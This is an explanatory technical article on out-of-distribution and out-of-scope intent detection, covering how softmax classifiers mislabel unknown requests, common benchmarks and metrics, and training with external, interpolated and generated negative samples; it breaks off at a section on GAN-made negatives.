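# Training a classifier to recognise unknown categories with external, interpolated and generated negative samples

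## Why classifiers mislabel inputs from unknown categories

A text classifier assigns each text it receives to one category from a fixed list. Dialogue systems use classifiers to detect intents, meaning what the user wants done, such as reporting a lost card. The classifier learns each intent from example sentences that people have labelled. Users eventually make requests that the developers didn't plan for, and because an ordinary classifier can only choose from its list, it assigns these requests to one of the intents it has learned. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, illustrate this failure with a personal-finance assistant that mistakes an unsupported question for a supported one and returns an unrelated answer. One family of remedies trains the classifier on extra examples, called negative samples,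 that stand in for the unplanned requests.

### A forced choice

Suppose the bank's assistant has three intents: lost card, failed top-up and exchange rate. A neural network first turns the customer's sentence into a feature vector, the list of numbers by which it represents an input, and from that it computes one score per intent, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities:

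p(k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3))

Suppose a customer asks for a mortgage, which fits none of the three categories, and the logits are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 9.41, gives probabilities of 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. The lost-card category has the highest probability, so the assistant starts the lost-card procedure with a nominal confidence of 79%.

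The three probabilities sum to one because the formula divides each exponential by the total of all three, so no probability is left for "none of these". Subtracting ten from every logit, as if the sentence offered far less evidence for each intent, leaves the probabilities unchanged because the same factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. A softmax output compares the known intents only with each other, so 79% for lost card means only that lost card scored well above the other two.

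The exponential also exaggerates the margins. Doubling the logits in the example raises the top probability from 79% to 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general version of this result for ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. As almost any input is scaled up, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the logits grow without limit and the top probability tends to 1. The theorem requires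 inputs that can grow without bound, which pixel values cannot. The language networks in most intent detectors are also not purely ReLU networks, so the case for text rests on experiments.

The problem also arises before the softmax, in the features the network learns. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training a network to tell cats from dogs does not require it to learn what distinguishes an airplane from both. They trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A detector that measured each feature vector's distance from the training data separated the dogs from the known categories barely better than chance, because the training task did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats.

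Classifiers can also make the opposite error and mistake a known request for an unknown one. A customer whose top-up has vanished may write a sentence that fits both "failed top-up" and "reverted top-up", two intents in a real banking dataset. The network may then split its probability evenly between them, and the low maximum probability wrongly suggests that the request is unknown. Li and colleagues distinguish this uncertainty about which label is right from uncertainty about whether any label applies.

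### Known and unknown classes

A known class is a category with labelled examples in the training data, and an unknown class is one that appears only after training. Papers also call unknown classes open, novel, out-of-scope or out-of-distribution. In open-set recognition, as Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) define it in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a model trains on K of N classes, receives inputs from all N once in use, and has to label inputs from the K correctly while detecting the rest. Every unknown class gets the same answer, "none of these", so the task has K+1 possible answers, but ordinary training covers only K of them.

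The simplest fix leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a rejection threshold. In the version described by Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, the classifier outputs its most probable class if that probability exceeds a threshold δ, and otherwise answers "out of scope". With δ at 0.6, the mortgage request above is still assigned to a known class. A threshold can help, though, because Hendrycks and Gimpel found that unknown inputs tend to get lower top probabilities than known ones, even when both are high. But Zhang and colleagues chose δ using a development set that contained unknown requests.

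How well a threshold works depends heavily on how close the unknown input is to the known classes. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, distinguish near unknowns, which belong to different classes in the same domain as the known ones, from far unknowns, which come from another domain. For a banking assistant, a request for a banking service it does not offer is near, and a request about an online TV service is far. Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a pre-trained language network, on 50 banking intents with ten examples each. It detected 94% of the far unknowns and 79% of the near ones. Accuracy on the known intents was also lower when the threshold was tuned for near unknowns, at 60%, than when it was tuned for far ones, at 70%.

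A classifier can mislabel a request from an unknown intent even when the words that intent shares with a known one are hidden. To test whether shared vocabulary caused the errors, the same team blanked out the words that confusable intents had in common. One request was about a water bill's due date, an intent they had withheld from training. It still contained "what day" and "my water", but the network gave a score of 0.84 to the known intent "bill balance".

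An unfamiliar input can still belong to a known category. A customer may report a lost card in slang or in the clipped style of a text message, and the correct label is still "lost card". Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, call this kind of change a background shift. They call the arrival of a new category a semantic shift, and their example is a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, call the first kind covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not.

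A classifier should reject inputs from unknown classes but still label unfamiliar inputs from known ones. When Arora and colleagues gave business reviews to a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews, its accuracy was 94.4%, slightly above the 93.8% it reached on film reviews. Rejecting the business reviews as unfamiliar would have discarded correct answers. A detector for unknown classes should reject the meal vouchers and accept the slang, but one that reacts to anything unfamiliar will often reject the slang too.

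### Training for a class without examples

Instead of using a threshold, developers can train a (K+1)-way classifier, which has one output for each of the K known classes and one for "none of these". The classifier is then trained on the same task it performs in use, which is to assign an input to a known class or reject it. The extra output has to learn from examples, which is difficult because a class with examples in the training data is, by definition, not unknown.

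Developers can still try to collect out-of-scope examples. Larson and colleagues paid crowd workers to write requests outside a list of 150 intents, but only about 69% of the requests were actually outside it, and someone who knew all 150 intents had to check the rest. With 100 out-of-scope examples in training, a (K+1)-way classifier built on BERT, another pre-trained language network, labelled 96.9% of the known requests correctly but recognised only 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones. A plain threshold on the same network recognised 52.3%. With 250 examples, the (K+1)-way classifier recognised 59.2%, so more examples help, but they are slow and expensive to gather.

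Hence the interest in negative samples that cost little to obtain, which come from three sources:

- External negatives are texts from a dataset unrelated to the task, such as the Wikipedia sentences that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used with their text classifiers.
- Interpolated negatives are averages of examples from different known classes, and Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, make them by taking a randomly weighted average of two feature vectors.
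- Generated negatives are texts that a generative model writes on request, as when Abbas and colleagues prompted the language model Llama 3 for them.

External, interpolated and generated negative samples can each train the extra output or push a K-way classifier towards even probabilities. All three depend on a guess about what users will ask later.

### The held-out-class test

To test the guess, researchers need unknown inputs with reliable labels, which they usually get by hiding some of a dataset's classes. Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020) follow the now-standard procedure in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*. They keep 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes as known and remove the rest from the training set. At test time they restore the removed classes under a single label, "open", and they average the results over ten runs. Zhan and colleagues choose the known classes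 at random and also keep the hidden ones out of the validation data, so that researchers can't tune settings on them.

Three datasets recur in this research. CLINC150, from Larson and colleagues, has 150 intents spread evenly over ten domains such as travel, banking and cooking, plus 1,200 queries that fit none of these intents. Banking, also called BANKING77, comes from *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020). Its 77 intents all belong to one domain, and some partly overlap. StackOverflow contains titles of programming questions under 20 topic tags. The selection comes from the work behind *Self-Taught Convolutional Neural Networks for Short Text Clustering* (2017).

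| Dataset | Classes | Training | Validation | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 150 | 15,000 | 3,000 | 5,700 | 23,700 |
| Banking | 77 | 9,003 | 1,000 | 3,080 | 13,083 |
| StackOverflow | 20 | 12,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 20,000 |

The CLINC150 row puts all 1,200 out-of-scope queries in the test set, as Zhan and colleagues do. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) instead tests on 1,000 of them, and notes that two earlier papers on the same dataset left out the out-of-scope queries altogether.

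The hidden classes of Banking are near unknowns, since every query concerns banking. CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries are harder to classify as near or far. Larson and colleagues describe them as similar in style, and often in topic, to the queries the system supports. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of them against single domains and found four related to banking and none to credit cards. Both descriptions can be right, because whether a query is near or far depends on the known classes. For example, "how are my sports teams doing" is an odd question for a bank but a reasonable one for a general assistant.

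The main alternative to a trained classifier is a general-purpose language model. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) compared the two, also on CLINC150. Claude recognised 85.6% of the out-of-scope queries, while a RoBERTa classifier trained for the task recognised 58.1%. Their accuracy on the known intents was comparable.

### Measuring success

Accuracy over K+1 classes is the share of all test inputs classified correctly, where the correct answer for an unknown input is "unknown". Zhan and colleagues report an accuracy of 19.79% on CLINC150 with 25% of the intents known and no negative samples. That is close to the best possible for a classifier that never answers "unknown", because the known intents (about 38, with 30 test queries each) account for only 1,140 of the 5,700 test queries, or 20%. The classifier got nearly all of those right and every other query wrong, since it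 had never seen an example of "unknown".

The other measures are easiest to follow on a small invented case. The three-intent assistant receives 20 known and 20 unknown requests, and its highest probability falls on one of four values:

| Highest probability | Known requests | Unknown requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 8 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the assistant accepts 18 of the known requests and rejects 14 of the unknown ones. If it gives 17 of the accepted known requests the right intent, its accuracy over K+1 classes is (17 + 14) / 40, or 77.5%.

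F1 on the unknown class combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of rejections that were correct, here 14 of 16, or 87.5%. Recall is the share of unknown requests that the assistant rejected, here 14 of 20, or 70%. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, which gives 78%. Many papers also report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of all K+1 classes, so the unknown class barely affects it when K is large.

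AUROC does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a random unknown input gets a higher "unknown" score than a random known one, with ties counting half, so random scoring gives 50%. Here, a lower top probability means a higher "unknown" score. The assistant ranks the equivalent of 360 of the 400 possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 90%.

FPR95 is the error rate on one group of inputs when the threshold is set so that the detector recognises 95% of the other group. Papers differ in whether the 95% refers to known or unknown inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues treat unknown inputs as the positive class. To catch 19 of the 20 unknown requests, the assistant must reject every request scoring 0.7 or below, including 4 of the 20 known ones, so the FPR95 is 20%. Abbas and colleagues treat known inputs as positive. To keep 19 of the 20 known requests, the assistant must accept every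 request scoring 0.5 or above, including 12 of the 20 unknown ones, so the FPR95 is 60%.

The same detector on the same test therefore scores 20% or 60% depending on the convention, so an FPR95 from one paper is not comparable with an FPR95 from the other. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a true positive rate of 90% instead of 95% for their text experiments, which lowers the figure further. AUROC does not have this problem because it stays the same when the two groups swap roles, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show.

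## How negative samples enter the training objective

A negative sample belongs to none of the K known classes, so developers have to decide what the network should output for it. They build that decision into the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. For a known example, the loss is usually cross-entropy, −log f_y(x), where f_y(x) is the probability the network gives to the correct class y of the input x. Cross-entropy is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0. Negatives add a second term to the loss, multiplied by a constant λ.

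### Four losses

A (K+1)-way classifier treats "none of these" as one more label:

loss = mean over known (x, y) of −log f_y(x) + λ · mean over negatives x′ of −log f_(K+1)(x′)

Suppose the bank's training set includes the mortgage request as a negative. Its logits for the three known intents were 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. If the new fourth logit starts at 0, "none of these" gets a probability of 9.6% and the negative's loss is 2.34. Increasing the fourth logit to 3.0, with the other three unchanged, raises the probability to 68% and lowers the loss to 0.38. *DROID* (2025), a paper on intent detection, describes this kind of training as effective when the negatives include both artificial feature vectors and open-domain text.

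Negatives often outnumber the examples of any one known class. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by weighting each example by N/(C·N_c), where N is the number of training examples, C is the number of classes including the extra class for negatives, and N_c is the number of examples in that example's class. The extra class then has the same total weight as each known class.

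Outlier exposure keeps K outputs and pushes them towards equality on negatives:

loss = mean over known (x, y) of −log f_y(x) + λ · mean over negatives x′ of −(1/K) · Σ_k log f_k(x′)

The second term is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the uniform distribution. Its minimum is log K, which it reaches when every known class gets probability 1/K. For the mortgage request, the term is 1.74 and its minimum is 1.10, and training can reduce it only by bringing the three logits closer together. In use, the system rejects inputs whose top probability is low. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly applied this loss to classifiers they had already trained. They chose λ so that accuracy on the known classes hardly changed, setting it to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

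Bisgin and colleagues use the same uniform targets under the name "entropic open-set loss". The survey *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (2025) describes a related, older method from 2006, which adds a penalty based on how far background examples lie from the decision boundary, on the principle that they should lie near it.

A separate binary detector leaves the choice among known classes to an ordinary classifier. It outputs a single number r(x), the probability that the system should reject x:

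loss = mean over known x of −log(1 − r(x)) + λ · mean over negatives x′ of −log r(x′)

Larson and colleagues tested a two-stage system of this kind, which first decides whether a query is in scope and then picks one of the 150 intents. Abbas and colleagues describe a lightweight version that adds one layer to an already trained classifier. The layer multiplies the feature vector by a list of weights and converts the result into a probability. Training changes only those weights, so the classifier's answers on known classes stay unchanged, and developers don't need its original training data. Abbas and colleagues used this version on a reward model, a language model that scores other models' answers, to separate chat from reasoning tasks. Its accuracy was 94.8% with generated negatives and 95.2% with real ones.

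The contrastive confidence loss, from Xu, Ren and Jia (2022), in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, compares negatives with known examples in pairs:

loss = mean over known (x, y) of −log f_y(x) + λ · mean over pairs (x, x′) of max(0, c(x′) − c(x))

Here c is the confidence, the highest of the K probabilities. If the mortgage request has a confidence of 0.79 and a known request has 0.70, the pair adds 0.09 to the loss. If the known request has 0.90, the pair adds nothing. A negative can therefore keep a high confidence as long as the known examples have a higher one. Xu and colleagues set λ to 1 and used 40 known examples and 40 negatives at each training step, which makes 1,600 pairs. They wanted a milder penalty than outlier exposure because some of the negatives from their text generator turned out to belong to known classes, and uniform targets do damage when applied to such examples.

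### What the best binary detector estimates

The binary loss is the easiest to analyse. Let p(x) be the density of known inputs at x, meaning how common inputs like x are among them, and let q(x) be the density of negatives. Give the two groups equal weight, so that λ = 1. The contribution of the point x to the average loss is

−p(x) · log(1 − r(x)) − q(x) · log r(x)

A network flexible enough to choose r(x) freely at every x will minimise this expression point by point. Its derivative with respect to r(x) is zero when p(x)/(1 − r(x)) = q(x)/r(x), which gives

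r(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by p(x) shows that r(x) depends only on the ratio q(x)/p(x). The formula has no term for the distance between x and the known data. A point that is very rare among known inputs still gets a low rejection probability if it is even rarer among the negatives.

For other values of λ, the result is λq/(p + λq). Changing λ moves the point at which r(x) crosses 50% but does not change how the detector ranks inputs. AUROC depends only on that ranking, so an ideal detector has the same AUROC for any λ.

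### An example in one dimension

Suppose each input is a single number. Known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and negatives follow one with mean 4 and variance 1. The logarithm of the density ratio is

log(q/p) = −(x − 4)²/2 + x²/2 = 4x − 8

It is zero at x = 2, halfway between the two means, so the ideal detector rejects everything above 2 and accepts everything below. It wrongly rejects 2.3% of known inputs and wrongly accepts 2.3% of negatives. Its AUROC is 99.8%.

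An input at x = −6 is six standard deviations below the mean of the known data, and only about one known input in a billion lies that far below it. But the log ratio there is −32, so the probability of rejection is about 1 in 80 trillion, which is lower than at 0, where the log ratio is −8. If the unknown inputs encountered in use clustered around −6 with variance 1, the detector would rank almost all of them as more likely to be known than the known inputs, and its AUROC would be close to 0%.

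A real training set would contain no examples near −6 from either group, so the output there depends on how the model extrapolates. Logistic regression, the simplest binary detector, fits a straight line to the log ratio, so it would extend 4x − 8 to −6 and beyond. A neural network may extrapolate differently, but if it extends the same line, there are no training examples there to correct it.

Adding negatives on the other side closes this gap. Let half the negatives come from around 4 and half from around −4, again with variance 1. The ratio becomes

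q/p = ½ · e^(4x − 8) + ½ · e^(−4x − 8)

At x = −6 the second term is about 4.4 million, so the detector rejects the input with near certainty. The boundaries now lie at about −2.17 and 2.17, and the detector behaves much like one that measures distance from zero.

This works because a single feature allows only two directions away from the known data. If each input also has a second, independent feature that is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 for both known inputs and negatives, that feature cancels out of the ratio. The detector then accepts an input at 0 on the first feature and 6 on the second with a probability of 99.97%, even though that input is as far from the known data as before. A text network's feature vector has hundreds of dimensions, so a few negative clusters leave most directions uncovered.

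If negatives are spread evenly over the whole space, q is constant, so the ratio depends on p alone and the best detector rejects inputs that are rare among known ones. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove this equivalence in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, then show that the approach fails in practice. They trained a binary detector to tell CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from uniformly random pixels. It separated the two perfectly, but on seven other kinds of unknown image its average AUROC was 45.9%, slightly worse than guessing. Random pixels almost never form anything like a photograph, so these negatives gave the detector no information about photographs of other things.

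The example also shows why the balance between the groups matters when a system uses a fixed threshold. Even with 250 out-of-scope examples, Larson and colleagues had 60 known training queries for each out-of-scope example. At that ratio, the boundary in the first version of the example moves from 2 to about 3.02, and the detector accepts 16% of the negatives. For their two-stage system, Larson and colleagues tried cutting the known queries to 1,000 and, separately, adding 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the negatives.

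### How far the losses estimate the same thing

In all four losses, the term that lowers confidence applies only where negatives occur, so switching losses would not by itself make a network reject −6. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what an ideal network would output under three of them: the extra class, outlier exposure and the binary detector. The results can be described with two quantities, a(x) = p/(p + q), which is the probability that x is known rather than negative, and m(x), which is the probability of the most likely known class, given that x is known.

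The binary detector estimates a(x) directly. An ideal (K+1)-way classifier assigns probability 1 − a(x) to the extra class, so subtracting that output from one also gives a(x). The classifier's highest probability among the known classes is a(x)·m(x), which is large only if the input looks known and clearly belongs to one class.

At each input x, outlier exposure in effect trains the network towards both the true class probabilities, with weight a(x), and the uniform distribution, with weight 1 − a(x). Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the weighted average of the two. The network's highest probability is then a(x)·m(x) + (1 − a(x))/K, where m(x) is the highest true class probability and K is the number of known classes.

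These scores can rank the same two inputs differently. Take the bank's three intents and compare a request that is almost certainly known but fits two intents equally well with one that may be unknown but would clearly be "lost card" if it were known:

| Score | Ambiguous request (a = 0.99, m = 0.50) | Doubtful request (a = 0.50, m = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| a, from the binary detector or the extra class | 0.990 | 0.500 |
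| a·m, the top known class of a (K+1)-way classifier | 0.495 | 0.490 |
| a·m + (1 − a)/K, from outlier exposure | 0.498 | 0.657 |

A threshold of 0.6 accepts the ambiguous request and rejects the doubtful one when applied to the first score, but does the reverse when applied to the outlier exposure score.

In an extreme case from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a classifier sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country, and half the photographs show the side that is the same in every country. Outlier exposure, with poker chips as negatives, trains the network to give every country equal probability on a chip. Equal probabilities are also correct for the common side of a coin, so both get the same score. A binary detector or an extra class easily separates the chips from the coins. Intent datasets have a milder version of this problem where two intents overlap. A request that fits two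 of 77 intents equally well still has a top probability of about 50%, far above the 1/77 target for negatives.

If the negatives match the unknowns met in use and the only aim is to detect unknown inputs, a(x) is the best possible score. Many systems should also decline known inputs that they would probably mislabel, which changes the best rule. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a rule that compares the top known-class probability with the density ratio, and that reduces to the ratio alone when only unknown inputs matter. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) assigns a loss to each kind of error and reaches a similar result, in which the best score adds the expected loss of the classifier's answer to a multiple of q/p. For the ambiguous top-up request, a low score may be what the bank wants,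 because the assistant can then ask the customer to clarify.

The same analysis applies to energy-based detection, which trains the network to make the energy, −log Σ_k exp(z_k), low on known inputs and high on negatives, where the z_k are the logits. Subtracting ten from every logit raises the energy by ten but leaves the softmax output unchanged, so this method uses information that the softmax discards. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that its ideal score ranks inputs exactly as a(x) does.

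These results assume ideal networks with unlimited data, so the team also trained real networks, using the same architecture and schedule for each design. Across five combinations of known images and negatives, an ordinary classifier wrongly accepted an average of 60.8% of unknown images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of known ones. Outlier exposure reduced this to 19.5%. The extra class gave 19.3% to 19.6%, depending on the score. A binary detector sharing a network with the classifier gave 18.9%, or 18.4% when combined with the classifier's confidence, but no design was best in all five settings.

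### Comparisons of detector design

Abbas and colleagues compared an extra class with a binary detector on text. The known classes were toxic and non-toxic online comments, so the (K+1)-way classifier had three outputs. Both designs used negatives written by Llama 3 and the same number of training samples. The binary design kept the original two-class classifier for labelling and fine-tuned a copy to detect unknown inputs. FPR95 here is the share of unknown inputs wrongly accepted.

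| Unknown inputs | Design | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | Three-way | 0.00% | 100.00% | 92.97% |
| School maths problems | Binary | 0.00% | 99.99% | 92.04% |
| Film reviews | Three-way | 10.16% | 97.66% | 89.95% |
| Film reviews | Binary | 8.13% | 97.97% | 92.04% |
| Statements about minorities | Three-way | 12.66% | 96.59% | 89.26% |
| Statements about minorities | Binary | 14.47% | 96.37% | 92.04% |

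Abbas and colleagues conclude that the designs perform similarly and that the gains come from the generated data. That is fair for detection, where each design does better on one of the two harder datasets. On both of those datasets, though, the three-way model was 2 to 3 points less accurate on the known classes. The binary design avoids that loss but requires two models.

Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2018 that classifiers with a reject class were less competitive than K-way classifiers trained towards uniform outputs, even when both learned from negatives. The two findings don't contradict each other, since Abbas and colleagues did not test uniform targets and Hendrycks and colleagues did not compare the reject class with a binary detector. The 2018 claim is also hard to assess because Hendrycks and colleagues remarked on it in their discussion without giving figures or specifying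 which score they took from the reject class.

The choice of score can greatly affect the results. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained an extra-class network with CIFAR-10 as the known data and tested it on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with different classes. The network wrongly accepted 72.0% of these near unknowns when the score was the extra output, but 55.2% when it was the top known-class probability, about the same as outlier exposure at 54.1%. On photographs of house numbers, which are far unknowns, the extra output did better, wrongly accepting 2.4% compared with 7.5% for the top known-class probability. Testing mainly on near unknowns and using only the extra output would therefore have made a reject class look inferior. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the top known-class probability as the safest choice when nobody knows what the unknown inputs will be like.

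Bisgin and colleagues provide some independent support for uniform targets. On large image datasets, training networks with uniform targets improved almost every method of rejecting unknown inputs that the team applied afterwards.

The result also depends on whether the detector and the classifier share a network. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the two separately on CIFAR-100 and combined their scores, the system accepted 41.9% of unknown images, compared with 33.1% when the detector and classifier shared every layer but the last. Sharing mostly improved the detector, because pairing the shared detector with a separately trained classifier gave 33.4%. This may help explain why the binary detector of Abbas and colleagues did so well, since it began as a copy of the classifier and inherited its features. A shared binary detector can also learn from unlabelled known inputs, which outlier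 exposure and the extra class cannot do directly. With labels for only 10% of the known images, it outperformed outlier exposure.

Xu and colleagues compared outlier exposure with their contrastive loss on four text datasets and found that which did better depended on the negatives. When the negatives were real examples of the classes that the test treated as unknown, outlier exposure had an average AUROC of 96.7% and the contrastive loss 88.0%. With generated negatives, some of which belonged to known classes, the contrastive loss did better, with 79.4% against 76.0%. With Wikipedia text the two were almost level, at 74.6% for outlier exposure and 74.1% for the contrastive loss. The AUROC of outlier exposure varied by more than 20 points across the three kinds of negatives, while the two losses never differed by more than 9 points on the same kind.

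## The view that real and varied data from elsewhere is enough

Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2018 that a network trained on many real examples from outside its task learns cues that an input doesn't belong, and that the same cues work on kinds of input it has never seen. Developers of a bank's classifier, for example, would not need to list in advance everything that customers will ask for, which is impossible. The team concluded that "real and diverse data is enough", whereas researchers had previously assumed that negatives must be synthetic or carefully selected to lie close to the known classes.

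For this to work, the external data must contain no examples of the known classes, since training would otherwise lower the network's confidence on inputs it should accept. The data must also be varied, so that it doesn't leave gaps like the one at −6 in the one-dimensional example. Developers can largely meet both conditions by choosing the corpus carefully.

They have much less control over whether unknown inputs differ from known ones in some of the same ways the negatives do. An encyclopedia sentence about a river has little in common with a request for a mortgage, but neither contains the words that mark a report of a lost card. The network will recognise the mortgage request as unknown if it has learned to lower its confidence when those words are missing, but not if it has learned to lower its confidence for encyclopedic prose.

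In an image experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, cues learned from one kind of negative carried over to another kind of unknown. They trained a classifier of house-number digits with photographs of natural scenes as negatives, then tested it on icons and emojis. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the icons and emojis, the classifier wrongly rejected 0.3% of the digits, compared with 11.4% before training on the negatives.

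### The procedure for text

The team tested the method on three text datasets. 20 Newsgroups has about 20,000 posts on 20 topics, TREC has 5,952 questions of 50 types, and SST has film reviews labelled positive or negative. The procedure was the same for each:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the known classes. The team used a two-layer GRU, a small recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time, and trained it for five epochs, or passes through the data.
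2. Prepare the negatives. The team split WikiText-2, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, into sentences, treated each sentence as one example and removed low-quality ones with simple filters.
3. Copy the trained classifier and fine-tune the copy for two epochs on known examples and negatives together, using the outlier exposure loss with λ at 1.0.
4. In use, reject any input whose top probability falls below a threshold.

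The team fixed λ early on and didn't adjust it for particular kinds of unknown input. Some competing methods of the time made such adjustments, which assumes knowledge a developer would not have.

The method works whether the negatives are added during fine-tuning or included from the start of training. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with negatives raised the classification error only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with negatives from the start gave an error of 4.26% and detected unknown images better, but it took more time and sometimes more memory.

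### The 2018 results

Each text classifier was tested on ten sets of text from other sources, including image captions, restaurant reviews, emails and blogs. The false alarm rate is the share of known inputs that the classifier rejects when its threshold is set to catch 90% of the unknown ones. The figures are averages over the ten sets and ten runs.

| Known classes | False alarms before | False alarms after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
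|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

On TREC, which has 500 test questions, false alarms fell from about 217 to about 4. (The paper's appendix gives a mean of 25.3% for SST after exposure, but the ten results listed there average 27.3%, as in the main text.)

These results established the method, but they come from small recurrent networks. A pre-trained network such as RoBERTa already detects most far unknowns with a plain threshold, so external negatives probably help it less. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) repeated the SST experiment with WikiText-2 and four of the same test sets. External negatives still helped, and mixing them to add variety helped further. But that experiment also used a recurrent network, so it does not show how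 much a pre-trained one would gain.

The text in these tests all came from other datasets, with no held-out classes from the same domain. The image experiments did include near unknowns, with mixed results. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on the classes of CIFAR-100, the false alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 43.5% to 28.0%. When they tested a classifier of 365 kinds of scene on 69 other kinds, the rate stayed at about 87%.

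### How much the choice of corpus matters

If the cues are general, one large corpus should work about as well as another. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced WikiText-2 with books from Project Gutenberg in the SST experiment, the average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 90.1%. Encyclopedia articles and old books differ greatly in style, so this is good evidence that the negatives don't have to be Wikipedia text, at least when the unknowns are far from the known categories.

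Zhan and colleagues ran a similar test on intents. They trained (K+1)-way classifiers on CLINC150 with external negatives from three sources: the Banking dataset, StackOverflow, and a mixture of about half a million sentences from question-answering data and from film and business reviews. The table gives accuracy over all K+1 classes.

| Source of external negatives | 25% of intents known | 50% known | 75% known |
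|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 89.36% | 87.35% | 87.19% |
| StackOverflow | 88.38% | 88.23% | 87.52% |
| Mixture | 88.44% | 88.33% | 88.08% |

The sources never differ by more than one percentage point. However, these classifiers were also trained on about four interpolated negatives for each external one, which could have hidden differences between the sources.

In a separate experiment by Zhan and colleagues, with 25% of the intents known, the mixture of external negatives alone raised accuracy only from 19.79% to 37.55%. F1 on the unknown class was 36.91%, which means the classifier recognised only about 23% of the unknown queries. Most of those queries belonged to hidden intents from the same ten domains as the known ones, so they were much closer to the known intents than the unknowns in the 2018 text experiments were to their known classes. Adding external negatives to interpolated ones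 still helped, raising accuracy from 81.96% to 88.44%. The external corpora therefore look interchangeable as a supplement, but external text alone was far from enough for this task.

The first premise may also not hold for the Banking row, because CLINC150 has banking intents of its own and some of the Banking queries may have belonged to known classes. Banking was the best of the three sources when few intents were known and the worst when more were. Such an overlap would produce this pattern, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

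Image research suggests that even a few external negatives can be enough. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) trained a binary classifier to separate one kind of object from random photographs. With 64 photographs as negatives, it beat the best earlier methods on a benchmark drawn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This is surprising given the one-dimensional example, because 64 photographs cannot surround a class in every direction.

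Ruff and colleagues suspected that each photograph is so informative because it contains features at many scales, from fine texture to overall shape. They tested this by blurring the negatives, which removes fine detail, and performance dropped quickly. This result may not apply to text, because an intent query averages about eight to twelve words and has no obvious counterpart to this range of scales. But Zhan and colleagues found that a few dozen external sentences improved accuracy noticeably, though by much less than interpolated negatives did.

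Random photographs also have limits as negatives for images. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) needed only 256 of them to beat earlier methods on the ImageNet benchmark, but found them uninformative for telling textures apart or spotting manufacturing defects. A scratched screw looks almost exactly like a good one, and a classifier can't learn the difference from unrelated photographs. Banking requests that the assistant doesn't support pose a similar problem, because they may differ from supported ones by a single word.

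### Real images against GAN-made ones

The claim that real data is enough was partly a claim that synthetic data is unnecessary. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains an image generator against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Kimin Lee and colleagues had trained a classifier alongside a GAN, teaching it to give low confidence to the GAN's images, which lay near the classifier's decision boundary. Hendrycks and colleagues ran the same code on two image datasets, then fine-tuned the resulting network with real photographs as negatives. False alarm rates are measured at a 95% detection rate.

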